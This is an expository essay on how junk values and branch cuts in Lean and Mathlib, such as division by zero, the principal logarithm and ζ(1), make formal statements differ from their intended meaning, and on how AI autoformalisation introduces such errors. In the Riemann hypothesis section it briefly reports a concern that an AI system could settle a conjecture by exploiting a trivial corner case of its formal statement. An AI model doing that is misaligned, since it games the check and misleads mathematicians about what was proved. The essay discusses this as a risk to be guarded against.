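The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to an integer. Fungrim's *entry a3a253*, from an online collection of formulas, gives an equivalent equation and lists it as valid for every complex z. K(z) is 0 when the imaginary part of z is greater than −π and at most π, 1 in the next horizontal strip of height 2π, and so on. Corless and colleagues warn that rounding (Im z + π)/(2π) down looks equivalent but differs when e^z is on the branch cut. For example, at z = πi, rounding up gives the correct value, 0, while rounding down gives 1.

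Corless and Jeffrey (1996), in *The Unwinding Number*, explain the name by picturing the exponential function as winding z around zero, so that one has to unwind to get z back. They defined K with the opposite sign. Later papers changed it to reduce the number of minus signs in formulas. With the later sign, the corrected rules for nonzero x and y are:

- log(xy) = log x + log y − 2πi·K(log x + log y)
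- √(xy) = √x·√y·(−1)^K(log x + log y)

The rule for repeated powers, for nonzero x and any complex y and z, becomes (x^y)^z = x^(yz)·e^(−2πi·z·K(y log x)).

In the proof that 1 = −1, log(−1) + log(−1) = 2πi and K(2πi) = 1, so the product rule gives √1 = i·i·(−1) = 1. In Clausen's argument, K(1 + 2πin) = n. The correction factor e^(−2πin(1+2πin)) simplifies to e^(4π²n²), which cancels the e^(−4π²n²) that led to the impossible result.

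Mathlib's theorem `Complex.log_exp_exists` states that for every z there is an integer n with log(e^z) = z + 2πin, but it does not specify which integer. `Complex.log_mul_eq_add_log_iff` states that for nonzero x and y, log(xy) = log x + log y holds exactly when arg x + arg y is in (−π, π]. A user can therefore prove in Lean that the rule fails for x = y = −1.

### What Mathlib returns for negative numbers

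The real versions of these functions return values that many readers would not expect. The table compares them with the complex versions. For complex numbers, the square root in the first row is the power (−4)^(1/2).

| Expression | Real numbers in Mathlib | Complex numbers in Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| √(−4) | 0 | 2i |
| log(−1) | 0 | πi |
| log(−e) | 1 | 1 + πi |
| (−8)^(1/3) | 1 | 1 + √3·i |

In each row the real value is the real part of the complex value. For powers this is the definition.

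According to Mathlib's *Real logarithm*, log x is log |x| when x is negative, and log 0 is 0. The documentation calls this extension unconventional and gives two reasons for it. It makes log(xy) = log x + log y true for all nonzero real x and y, and it gives the logarithm the derivative 1/x everywhere except at 0. When Lean users discussed the choice in April 2020 (Zulip Chat Archive, 2020), Scott Morrison noted that it would match the real part of the complex logarithm, and Buzzard suggested that log |x| was useful as the indefinite integral of 1/x.

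The value Mathlib assigns to the logarithm of a negative number is easy to get wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits collections of formal statements, partly with automated warnings for functions used outside their domain. An appendix lists the real logarithm as 0 for every x ≤ 0, but Mathlib's theorem `Real.log_eq_zero` states that log x = 0 exactly when x is 0, 1 or −1. At x = −e, for example, the value is 1. A reader who relied on the appendix would misread any statement that takes the logarithm of a negative number other than −1.

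The choice also changes which step of an old fallacy is wrong. The argument starts with 0 = log 1 = log((−1)²) = 2 log(−1), concludes that log(−1) = 0, and exponentiates to get −1 = e⁰ = 1. With Mathlib's real logarithm, log(−1) is 0, and every step up to that point is valid. The error is in the last step, because e^(log x) = x requires x to be positive, and for negative x, e^(log x) is −x. With the complex logarithm, e^(log(−1)) = −1 is correct, and the error is in replacing log((−1)²) with 2 log(−1).

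For negative x, Mathlib's *Power function on ℝ* sets x^y equal to e^(y log x)·cos(πy), and describes the definition as somewhat arbitrary. With x = −8 and y = 1/3, the first factor is 2 and the second is cos(π/3) = ½, so (−8)^(1/3) = 1. Many schoolbooks would give −2, since (−2)³ = −8. Squaring that cube root gives 4, but Mathlib's formula gives (−8)^(2/3) = 4·cos(2π/3) = −2.

Integer powers keep their usual values, so (−8)² is still 64. The laws that connect roots with powers require a nonnegative base. For example, `Real.rpow_inv_natCast_pow`, which says that cubing x^(1/3) gives x back, needs 0 ≤ x. Without that condition, the lemma would imply that 1³ = −8, because Mathlib defines (−8)^(1/3) as 1.

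The value at a negative base depends on the library. In Rocq's *Library Stdlib.Reals.Rpower*, x^y is 1 for every negative x. This happens to match Mathlib's value for (−8)^(1/3), but, as the documentation warns, it makes (−8)² equal to 1 if someone uses this function instead of the ordinary integer power.

### Following a logarithm along a path

The examples so far apply a rule without meeting the condition Mathlib attaches to it. A written argument may instead use a logarithm other than the principal one without saying so. Suppose a point moves once anticlockwise around the unit circle, with position e^(it) at time t, for t from 0 to 2π. A mathematician who "follows the logarithm along the path" means the continuous function L(t) = it, which starts at 0 and ends at 2πi. The principal logarithm agrees with L until t = π, then drops by 2πi and ends at 0.

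Someone translating the argument into Lean may write `Complex.log` for this logarithm, since the written version has only "log". The result then depends on the argument's claims about the logarithm.

If the theorem states that the logarithm increases by 2πi around the circle, the translation is false. The path ends where it began, so the principal logarithm has the same value at both ends. A proof that relies on continuity also fails in Lean, because Mathlib's theorem `Continuous.clog` requires the path to avoid zero and the negative real axis, and the circle crosses that axis at −1.

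Other translations are true but have a different meaning. Dividing the change in the continuous logarithm by 2πi gives the number of times a closed path goes around zero, and proving that this is always an integer takes some work. With the principal logarithm, the result is 0 for every closed path, so it is easy to prove that it is an integer, but it no longer counts the times the path goes around zero. Similarly, a theorem may state that every path avoiding zero has a continuous logarithm. If the translation leaves out the word "continuous", the principal logarithm satisfies the weaker statement.

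Translating an unspecified logarithm as the principal logarithm is harmless if the path never meets the branch cut, because the principal logarithm is continuous along such a path. It is also harmless if the logarithm appears only in expressions such as e^(n·log z) with n an integer, since a jump of 2πi in the logarithm doesn't change the result. If the exponent is ½ instead, the jump changes the sign. After one trip around the unit circle starting at 1, the continuous square root that starts at 1 ends at −1, whereas the principal root returns to 1.

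In the remaining cases, the user can repair the translation by stating the theorem about a function L, with the hypotheses that L is continuous and that e^(L(t)) equals the position at every time t. The principal logarithm of the position is then L(t) − 2πi·K(L(t)), where K is the unwinding number. On the circle, the subtracted term is 0 up to t = π and 2πi afterwards.

Corless and Jeffrey describe a case where, on the principal branch, the usual solution of z^w = y, namely z = y^(1/w), fails. For z^(2/13) = i it gives z = i^(13/2), but raising that number to the power 2/13 does not give i. No complex number solves the equation, because the principal angle of z is at most π, so the angle of z^(2/13) is at most 2π/13, while the angle of i is π/2.

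The equation does have a solution on a Riemann surface, which replaces the plane with infinitely many copies joined like a spiral staircase. Each point then includes a count of turns around zero, and the usual rules for logarithms and powers hold without correction. Corless and Jeffrey did not propose that software should work this way, partly because it isn't clear how to add two points on the surface. They also doubted that people who ask a computer to solve z^w = y have the principal branch in mind, and wrote that a user who knew the difference would be "very sophisticated indeed".

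Symbolic integration has the same problem on the real line. For example, the derivative of 2 arctan(3 tan(x/2)) is 3/(5 − 4 cos x) wherever the formula has a derivative. Subtracting the formula's values at 0 and 2π gives 0 for the integral over that interval, but the integrand is positive throughout, and the correct answer is 2π. At x = π the tangent jumps from +∞ to −∞ and the arctangent from π/2 to −π/2, so the formula drops by 2π. Moir, Corless and Jeffrey (2021), in *An unwinding number pair for continuous expressions of integrals*, looked for formulas that are continuous wherever the true integral is.

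In Lean, a user who wants to evaluate the integral by subtracting the end values has to prove that the formula is continuous on the whole interval, and it isn't. The expression causes no error message. At x = π its value is 0, because tan(π/2) is a division by zero, which Lean defines as 0.

### The same errors in computer algebra

Developers of computer algebra systems, which manipulate formulas symbolically, ran into these problems decades before proof assistants were common in mathematics. *Understanding Branch Cuts of Expressions* (England, Bradford and colleagues, 2013) notes that most such systems use single-valued functions with branch cuts.

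William Kahan's 1987 paper on branch cuts for complex functions used the fact that computer arithmetic can distinguish +0 from −0. The logarithm of a number on the negative real axis then has imaginary part π if the number's own imaginary part is +0, and −π if it is −0. This restores some identities on the cut. Corless and colleagues found the idea attractive but objected that it does not settle what to do when a user types log(−1). Signed zeros also do not help away from the cut. At z = −1 + i, for instance, log(z²) and 2 log z differ by 2πi.

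Higham (2020), in *What Is the Matrix Unwinding Function*, credits Corless, Hare and Jeffrey with introducing the unwinding number in 1996 to help implement computer algebra over the complex numbers. The original motivation was a bug in an early version of the program DERIVE, which simplified sin(arcsin z) to −z when z > 1, although the answer should always be z. Others had defined similar functions earlier, including Apostol in 1974.

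DERIVE stored inverse trigonometric functions as arctangents. It used the formulas arcsin z = arctan(z/√(1 − z²)) and sin(arctan w) = w/√(1 + w²). Combining them gives

sin(arcsin z) = z / (√(1 − z²)·√(1/(1 − z²))).

For z > 1, the number 1 − z² is negative, so both roots are positive multiples of i. Their product is therefore −1, not the 1 that cancelling them would give. The developers fixed the bug by rewriting the second formula as sin(arctan w) = w·√(1/(1 + w²)), which differs from the original only on the branch cut.

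Similar errors persisted after that bug was fixed. In *Series crimes*, Stoutemyer (2012) reported that several systems' series expansions at branch points were wrong in some directions of the complex plane. He invited readers to test their own software on (z² + z³)^(3/2). An easy mistake near zero is to factor out (z²)^(3/2) as z³, which leaves z³(1 + z)^(3/2). At z = −0.1, the original expression is about 0.00085, and the simplified one is about −0.00085.

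References and programs also disagreed about which branch to use. Corless and colleagues compared values of arccot(−1), an angle whose cotangent is −1. Mathematica returned −π/4 and Maple returned 3π/4. Matlab returned −π/4 in numerical calculations and 3π/4 in its symbolic toolbox. Both values are legitimate, but a formula copied unchanged from one system to another can change its meaning.

A system that replaces √(z²) with z doesn't record when the replacement is valid. Corless and Jeffrey wanted systems to write z·(−1)^K(2 log z) instead, and to set K to 0 only when the user's assumptions justified it, so that the condition stays in the formula. In Lean, the user has to prove the condition. Mathlib's theorem that (z²)^(1/2) = z requires z to have a positive real part, while for real numbers Mathlib has √(x²) = |x| with no condition. The cancellation behind the DERIVE bug needs the rule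 (1/x)^(1/2) = 1/x^(1/2), which Mathlib states as `Complex.inv_cpow` with the hypothesis that arg x is not π. Since 1 − z² has argument π when z > 1, nobody could use the rule to prove that sin(arcsin z) = −z.

These conditions can describe complicated regions even when the formulas are short. Corless and Jeffrey plotted where log(e^(z³)) = z³ holds and found a six-pointed star whose arms get thinner as they extend to infinity. A Lean user has to prove that the imaginary part of z³ is greater than −π and at most π for the z in question, but doesn't have to describe the star.

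## When the hidden assumption is in the theorem statement

### Why the kernel cannot help

In the false proofs so far, the hidden condition appeared when a proof used a rule that required it, but a theorem statement doesn't use any rules. Lean accepts a/b in a statement as long as a and b are numbers of the same type, even if b might be zero. The statement then also covers the case b = 0, where Lean takes a/0 to be 0. Nothing in the file records what the writer meant, so the kernel cannot detect whether the statement differs from it.

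A formal statement can also be wrong for reasons other than junk values. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, gives a short Lean definition named `FermatsLastTheorem`, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 is a counterexample. The definition still compiles, but no proof of it would, so anyone who tries to prove it will get stuck and may look for the reason. A defect that leaves the statement provable gives no such warning.

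### Four ways a statement can go wrong

A term in a theorem statement is unguarded if the statement omits the condition the term needs to have its ordinary meaning, such as b ≠ 0 for a/b. An unguarded division can make the statement false, easier to prove than intended, true for an unintended reason, or vacuous.

The claim that a/a = 1 for every rational number a is false in Lean, but most readers who saw it on paper would assume a is nonzero.

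The next two theorems differ only in the type of number:

```lean
theorem over_reals : ∃ x : ℝ, (x ^ 2 - 2) / (x - 1) = 0 :=
  ⟨1, by norm_num⟩

theorem over_rationals : ∃ x : ℚ, (x ^ 2 - 2) / (x - 1) = 0 :=
  ⟨1, by norm_num⟩
```

The symbol ∃ means "there exists", and the angle brackets contain an example, here 1, with a proof that it works. In ordinary mathematics, a fraction is zero only if its numerator is zero, so the first theorem requires a real number whose square is 2. In Lean, x = 1 is enough because the fraction becomes −1/0, which is 0. The intended claim is true, but the formal one is much easier to prove. Over the rational numbers, the intended claim is false because no rational number squares to 2, but the same proof works.

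A message in the Zulip Chat Archive mentions a similar statement about natural numbers, that for every n there is a k with n/k = k. In Lean, k = 0 works for every n. No positive k works for n = 2, because division of natural numbers rounds down, so 2/k is 2 for k = 1, 1 for k = 2, and 0 for every larger k.

Suppose a theorem assumes that a function f on the rational numbers satisfies f(x)/x = 1 for every x. On paper, this means that f(x) = x wherever x is not zero. In Lean, the hypothesis also covers x = 0, where it becomes 0 = 1 because Lean defines division by zero as 0. No function satisfies this hypothesis, so the theorem is vacuous, and a user can prove both that f(2) = 2 and that f(2) = 5.

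Which of these effects occurs depends on whether the unguarded term is in the hypothesis or the conclusion. A theorem of the form "if P, then Q" is stronger when P is easier to satisfy and weaker when Q is easier to satisfy. The junk value determines whether the part containing the term holds in the case that mathematicians leave undefined.

| Place of the unguarded term | The junk value makes the formula true | The junk value makes the formula false |
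|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The theorem must cover an extra case and may be false, like "if a/b = 0, then a = 0" | The extra case drops out, usually harmlessly, as in "if a/b = 1, then a = b"; but a hypothesis about every x can never hold, and the theorem is vacuous |
| Conclusion about every x | The extra case is true as well, as in (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c | The theorem is false, like a/a = 1 |
| Conclusion that some x exists | The extra case counts as an example, so the theorem is easier than intended or true for an unintended reason | No effect |

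The same equation can be safe as a hypothesis but unsafe as a conclusion. "If a/b = 1, then a = b" is true in Lean without any extra condition. Lean defines a/0 as 0, so the hypothesis already excludes b = 0. The converse, "if a = b, then a/b = 1", fails when both numbers are zero. A reader therefore can't judge a statement just by listing the functions in it that have junk values.

### Junk values inside a proof

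A long proof may divide by zero in places that nobody will read, but this does no harm if the theorem's statement doesn't depend on division. Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati (2025), in *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean*, explain this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that xⁿ + yⁿ ≠ zⁿ for positive whole numbers x, y and z and any whole number n > 2. The statement needs only addition, powers, order and inequality, and none of these has a junk value here. The proof uses division and integration, but the values that Lean assigns to 1/0 or to a divergent integral cannot change the theorem's meaning. They also cannot help to prove the theorem if it is false, by the argument Paulson gave for conservative definitions.

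When Meiburg and colleagues wrote, the formal proof in their example was hypothetical. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its AI model Claude has since written one, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Someone who only wants to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true doesn't have to check any of these for junk values, but should still check that the final statement excludes zero, which the version on Buzzard's blog does not. Anyone who wants to use an intermediate theorem elsewhere has to read its statement with the same care.

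The protection does not cover the definitions that the statement uses, whether directly or through other definitions. Meiburg and colleagues encountered this in their own theorem about telling quantum states apart. Suppose an experimenter receives either many copies of a state ρ or some state from a given set of alternatives. The theorem gives the rate at which the chance of mistaking an alternative for ρ shrinks as the number of copies grows. It expresses this rate using the relative entropy D(ρ‖σ), which measures how well ρ can be distinguished from another state σ.

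By the textbook definition, D(ρ‖σ) is a finite number given by a formula with logarithms if the support of ρ is contained in that of σ, and infinite otherwise. (Roughly, it is infinite when some measurement can give a result for ρ that is impossible for σ.) The usual Lean convention would be to return 0 instead of infinity, so that D is always a real number. That would have made the proof easier, because Mathlib supports real numbers much better than numbers that may be infinite.

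Returning 0 where D should be infinite would also have changed the theorem, which takes the smallest value of D over all the alternatives σ. A σ with infinite D would then give the minimum, and the formula would give a rate of 0 even where the true rate is positive. Meiburg and colleagues therefore let D be infinite, which meant that some familiar rules of algebra no longer held. For example, x times π/x is π for every positive x, but as x grows the two factors tend to ∞ and 0. Lean defines ∞·0 as 0, so multiplying the limits gives 0 instead of π.

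The more accurate definition also exposed a gap in the published proof they were formalising. One step subtracted two relative entropies and cancelled terms as if they were finite, although ∞ − ∞ has no agreed value. Lean rejected the step, and they repaired it using only sums. They say they could not have caught the error with the less accurate definition. A junk value in a definition can change the theorem and can also hide a mistake in the written proof.

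Some junk values in definitions are correct. In the finite case, the formula for D takes the logarithm of a matrix, and that logarithm could be infinite. Mathlib sets log 0 = 0, which keeps the result finite and gives exactly the value physicists want.

Reading all the definitions behind a statement can be a lot of work. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what the theorem's formal statement means. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list.

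He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable if the likely error is a definition that describes the wrong group, because the list would then omit a real group and the theorem would be false. The proof is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

### The zeta function at 1

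The Riemann hypothesis shows how a junk value can enter a statement without anybody choosing it. For complex numbers s with real part greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

It extends in exactly one way to a differentiable function on all complex numbers except 1. The extended function has a pole at 1, meaning it grows without bound as s approaches 1, roughly like 1/(s − 1). It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½.

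Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe adding the zeta function to Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. When Loeffler first announced a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis, it said in effect that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not a negative even integer, then s has real part ½. This wording works on paper, where 1 cannot be a zero because the function has no value there. In Lean the function does have a value at 1, and it was far from obvious what that value was. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if it were 0, then s = 1 would satisfy both conditions but have real part 1, so the formal statement would be false wherever the true zeros were.

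The value at 1 results from the way Mathlib constructs the function. The construction starts with a function Λ₀, defined by an integral, which is differentiable everywhere. It then sets

Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s)

and, except at s = 0, where ζ has the value −½,

ζ(s) = g(s)·Λ(s), with g(s) = π^(s/2)/Γ(s/2).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to other numbers. Since Γ(½) = √π, g(1) = 1. The pole of ζ comes from the term 1/(1 − s), but at s = 1 Lean evaluates this term as 1/0 = 0. So in Lean, ζ(1) = Λ₀(1) − 1, which is finite.

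To find this number, one can rearrange the definition for s near 1:

g(s)·(Λ₀(s) − 1/s) = ζ(s) − g(s)/(s − 1).

As s approaches 1, the left side approaches Λ₀(1) − 1, the value we want. On the right, ζ(s) is close to 1/(s − 1) + γ, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant, and g(s) is close to 1 + ½(γ + log 4π)(s − 1). The two terms 1/(s − 1) cancel, which gives

ζ(1) = γ − ½(γ + log 4π) = ½(γ − log 4π) ≈ −0.98.

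So the value is not 0, and the first wording was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. To prove this in Lean, Loeffler and Stoll first had to add a theorem that ζ(s) − 1/(s − 1) approaches γ as s approaches 1, which the project needed only for this purpose. They then used numerical bounds on the constants to prove `riemannZeta_one_ne_zero`, the theorem that ζ(1) ≠ 0. According to the documentation in Mathlib's *Asymptotics of ζ s as s → 1 or s → 0*, ζ(1) is mathematically undefined, and the formula describes only the value that the construction produces. The formula for Λ₀(1), by contrast, doesn't depend on any convention about division.

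A different construction could easily have given ζ(1) = 0. Loeffler and Stoll mention the alternating series η(s) = 1 − 1/2^s + 1/3^s − …, which equals (1 − 2^(1−s))·ζ(s) and converges whenever s has positive real part. A natural definition of ζ(s) there would be η(s)/(1 − 2^(1−s)). At s = 1 the numerator is log 2 and the denominator is 0, so Lean would return 0, and the first wording of the Riemann hypothesis would have been false.

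Mathlib's present wording, which Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* reproduces, excludes the point. Mathlib calls the statement `RiemannHypothesis`, and this short theorem spells out what it implies for a single number s:

```lean
theorem rh_at (rh : RiemannHypothesis) (s : ℂ)
    (hzero : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (htriv : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))
    (hone : s ≠ 1) : s.re = 1 / 2 :=
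  rh s hzero htriv hone
```

The hypothesis `rh` assumes that the Riemann hypothesis is true. To apply it to s, a user must show that ζ(s) = 0, that s is not a negative even integer, and that s is not 1. It then follows that the real part of s is ½. The second condition uses n + 1 instead of n because Lean's natural numbers start at 0.

In the discussion that Boldt began, Buzzard said that the condition s ≠ 1 is not strictly necessary. It is still useful, because readers can understand the statement without knowing the function's value at 1, and the meaning would stay the same if someone constructed the function another way. The wording now matters a great deal because Levent Alpöge's AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026, proves exactly Mathlib's statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms this.

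The extended Riemann hypothesis makes a similar claim about Dedekind zeta functions, a family that includes ζ, but its obvious formal version is provably false. Mathlib defines these functions only by their series, and its infinite sums return 0 when the series does not converge. The function in Lean is therefore 0 at s = ¾, for example, while the hypothesis requires a real part of ½. Google DeepMind, which maintains a collection of formally stated conjectures, left this one out for that reason.

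A correct version of this statement needs a definition that extends the function beyond the region where the series converges. Adding s ≠ 1 would exclude only one point, but the junk values fill a whole region. Requiring s to have real part greater than 1, where the series converges, would make the statement vacuous, because Dedekind zeta functions have no zeros there and so no s would satisfy the hypotheses.

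Loeffler and Stoll called the ζ(1) episode "somewhat embarrassing" and saw a more serious risk for automated mathematics. An AI system could prove or disprove a conjecture by exploiting an uninteresting corner case of its formal statement, and mathematicians could believe it had settled the real question.

### Integrals that may not exist

Boldt's other example was the rule for changing variables in an integral, where Mathlib gives every non-integrable function the integral 0. (A function may fail to be integrable because the area under its graph is infinite, for instance.) In one dimension, for a differentiable function f that never takes the same value twice on a set S, the rule says

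∫ over f(S) of g(y) dy = ∫ over S of |f′(x)|·g(f(x)) dx.

Mathlib's version has no hypothesis about g. Take S to be the interval from 0 to 1, f(x) = x² and g(y) = 1/y. The left side is the integral of 1/y from 0 to 1, and the right side is the integral of 2x/x² = 2/x over the same interval. Both integrals are infinite on paper, but the equation holds in Lean because both are 0 there.

The equality holds for every g because of the companion theorem that Gouëzel cited, `integrableOn_image_iff_integrableOn_abs_det_fderiv_smul`. By that theorem, g is integrable on f(S) exactly when |f′(x)|·g(f(x)) is integrable on S. Either both integrals exist and the textbook rule applies, or neither exists and Lean sets both to 0, so the mismatch that Boldt feared cannot occur. The textbook rule usually means both that the integrals are equal and that one exists if the other does. In Lean these are two theorems,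 and a user who needs the full textbook meaning has to use both.

Other rules for integrals are false without the integrability hypothesis. In Mathlib, the rule that the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals requires both functions to be integrable. Between 0 and 1, the functions 1/x and 1 − 1/x are not integrable, so Lean assigns each the integral 0. Their sum is the constant 1, whose integral is 1, so without its hypotheses the rule would imply that 1 = 0.

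Mathlib sets the integral of a non-integrable function to 0. Proving that the integral of g is 5 therefore shows that g is integrable, but proving that it is 0, or at most 5, does not. For example, the integral of 1/x from 0 to 1 diverges, so in Lean it equals 0 and is at most 5. Mathlib also gives a function the derivative 0 wherever it has none, so a theorem that a function has zero derivative at some point might be true only because the function has a corner there, as |x| does at 0.

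Meiburg and colleagues faced a similar problem in their main theorem, which on paper is an equation between two limits. If neither sequence has a limit, the equation compares two junk values and gives no information about the sequences. They instead formalized the theorem as the statement that both sequences converge to the same number, which means that the limits exist and are equal. For an upper bound on an integral, the corresponding statement is that g is integrable and its integral is at most 5.

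## How automatic translation introduces the error

### One exercise, translated

Autoformalisation is the use of an AI system to translate ordinary mathematics into a formal language. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a set of university lecture notes, splits it into two tasks: translating a theorem's statement, and finding a proof once the formal statement is fixed. The kernel checks the proof, but nothing comparable checks that the statement was translated correctly. Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof translated about a million competition problems this way to build its training material, and another prover, Goedel-Prover, used 1.64 million translated statements.

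A typical textbook exercise asks for a proof that, for every n,

1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n² < 1.

The usual solution observes that 1/k² is less than 1/(k − 1) − 1/k, so the sum is less than 1 − 1/n. An AI translator might produce this formal statement, with `sorry` where the proof should go:

```lean
theorem sum_lt_one (n : ℕ) :
    (∑ k ∈ Finset.Icc 2 n, 1 / k ^ 2) < 1 := by
  sorry
```

`Finset.Icc 2 n` is the set of whole numbers from 2 to n, and ∑ adds up 1/k² for each k in that set. The statement follows the exercise almost symbol for symbol, and Lean compiles it. But it is far easier to prove than the exercise, because in Lean it amounts to 0 < 1.

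### Choosing types

The error comes from a translator's first step, giving each variable a type. Because n is the sum's upper limit, the obvious type for it is ℕ, the natural numbers, and Lean infers that k is a natural number too. Division of natural numbers rounds down, so 1/4, 1/9 and every later term become 0. Writing `(k : ℝ)` in the fraction repairs the statement, because Lean then converts k to a real number before dividing. Converting the finished sum would not work, because the terms would already have been rounded.

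Subtraction has a similar problem, since 3 − 5 is 0 in the natural numbers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *FORMALRX*, a study of translation errors, that this is easy to overlook inside an absolute value. If a translator subtracts two natural numbers and only then converts the result to an integer, |3 − 5| becomes 0 instead of 2.

A type can also include a value that the text excludes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of the phrase "for all positive integers n", which a translator may write as `(n : ℕ)` without adding the hypothesis 0 < n. The formal statement then also covers n = 0, and if it divides by n, it includes a division by zero that the original wording ruled out.

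### Choosing definitions

Next, the translator has to match the words of the text with definitions in the library. Mathlib has several logarithms, including `Real.log`, `Complex.log` and `Nat.log`, which rounds down to a whole number. If the text has only "log", the translator has to choose from context, and none of these three is right for a logarithm followed continuously along a path.

Some wrong translations are harder to spot because they are closer to the intended meaning. *CriticLean* (Peng, Yao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for judging translations and mentions "all eigenvalues are 1" translated as "the determinant is 1". The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so a matrix with eigenvalues 2 and ½ has determinant 1 even though neither eigenvalue is 1.

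Even a recommended translation can contain a junk value. Lean's integral sign produces a number, not a function, so Wang and colleagues advise translators to express "F is an antiderivative of f" as `deriv F = f`, meaning that the derivative of F is f. Under this translation, the function that is 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise would count as an antiderivative of 0. Its derivative is 0 away from the jump, and at the jump, where the derivative doesn't exist, Lean returns the junk value 0. In ordinary calculus, only constant functions are antiderivatives of 0. Mathlib's `HasDerivAt` avoids the problem because it requires the derivative to exist at the point.

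### Writing the hypotheses

A textbook rarely puts all of a theorem's conditions in the theorem. Some come pages earlier, in a sentence such as "throughout this chapter, n is positive", and others in a clause tacked on at the end. Ammanamanchi and colleagues show a problem about the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, which gives a formula containing a further letter, u, "where u is the substitute for y − 2x". The formal version declares u as an integer and never connects it to x and y. It also declares n, the exponent in the formula, as an arbitrary natural number, although each solution should have its own n. The statement therefore claims that one formula holds for every u and every n at once, which is absurd. (The original problem was wrong too, because it had swapped x and u in the formula.)

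Writers leave other conditions unstated because the notation implies them. If a translator copies only a/b into Lean, the assumption that b is not zero is lost. The checklist in *CriticLean* includes checking whether the translation has added such conditions, including nonzero divisors and nonnegative numbers under square roots.

Losing a condition does not always cause an error. Wang and colleagues give the example of a theorem that assumes a·1/b = 1 and concludes a = b, but omits the hypothesis b ≠ 0. The theorem is still true in Lean, for the same reason that "if a/b = 1, then a = b" needs no extra condition.

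Ammanamanchi and colleagues discuss an exercise from Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook. Given a linear map T on a vector space V, the exercise asks for a subspace U that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T and on which T still takes all its values. The formal version omits the condition that V is finite-dimensional. The theorem holds without this condition, although they write that it is needed, because any complement of the null space will do for U and the axiom of choice guarantees a complement in every dimension. The formal statement is therefore unfaithful to the exercise, but it is true and more general. Someone who compares the two texts line by line will find the omission, but needs to know some linear algebra to tell whether it matters.

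### What compiling checks

The translator then submits the statement to Lean, which checks that the brackets match, every name is defined and the types fit together. For example, it would reject an attempt to add a number to a theorem. Lean doesn't compare the statement with the original text because it never receives that text.

The lecture notes give a statement meant to express that every prime greater than 2 is odd. It assumes that p is prime and that p = 4, and concludes that p is odd. The statement compiles. It also has a two-line proof, because 4 is not prime and the theorem is therefore vacuous.

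Lean can also hide a typo. With the setting `autoImplicit` on, it treats an undeclared letter as a new variable. Suppose a translator declares n, assumes n ≠ 0 and then mistypes the divisor as m. Lean adds m as a separate variable, and the file compiles even though the statement assumes nothing about m. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend switching the setting off for machine translation so that Lean reports the unknown letter.

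Wang and colleagues unintentionally ran a large test of what compilation detects. They had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, plant errors in 17,825 statements that they took to be correct. Of the resulting 70,832 faulty statements, 80% compiled. The failures they describe came mostly from outdated syntax and from names that clashed with Mathlib's, so even the 20% that failed is little evidence that the compiler detects wrong meanings.

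In a smaller experiment, Goedel-Formalizer-8B, a small specialised translator, made eight attempts at each of 100 problems. About half of the attempts compiled, and another AI model judged at least one attempt correct for 42 of the problems. The translator then received its faulty translations back with an explanation of the error and tried again. This feedback improved compilation much faster than correctness. In the first round, which covered 47 problems, nearly 96% of the new attempts compiled and every problem had at least one that did, but only 22 problems had a correct one. After three rounds, the total number of problems with a correct translation had risen from 42 to 49.

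### What filtering leaves in

Most pipelines therefore filter the statements that compile. One method has a model translate the formal statement back into English and compares the result with the original. Wang and colleagues note that this can hide an error. In the faulty sum above, for example, `1 / k ^ 2` is translated back as 1/k², which matches the exercise exactly, so the comparison misses the error.

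Some pipelines discard statements that a prover can refute. This removes false translations, such as a/a = 1 for every a, but not true ones that are too easy, such as 0 < 1. Keeping only statements that a prover can prove is riskier, because a translation that accidentally makes a problem easier is more likely to pass.

A model can also compare the formal statement with the text directly. *M2F* (2026) describes a system that translates whole textbooks and uses such comparisons only to prioritize statements for review, because the translator and the reviewer are both AI models and may miss the same errors. A human expert makes the final decision.

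### How n^(3/2) became n

A human check can fail too. The mathematician Terence Tao helps run a project that uses Lean to formalise results related to the prime number theorem. Its part on least common multiples needed an inequality, which GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, translated from the written version. AlphaProof proved the formal statement very quickly, but a contributor then pointed out that the statement was wrong.

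Tao (2026) explained in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* that the statement used natural-number division in several places where the text meant real division. One was the exponent in n^(3/2). Natural-number division rounds 3/2 down to 1, so Lean treated n^(3/2) as n. At n = 100, this gives 100 instead of 1,000.

Making the base a real number would not have helped, because Lean chooses the type of the exponent separately:

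```lean
theorem exponent_rounds (x : ℝ) : x ^ (3 / 2) = x := by
  norm_num
```

By default, Lean treats the 3 and 2 in an exponent as natural numbers. To get the intended power, one has to write `x ^ (3 / 2 : ℝ)`.

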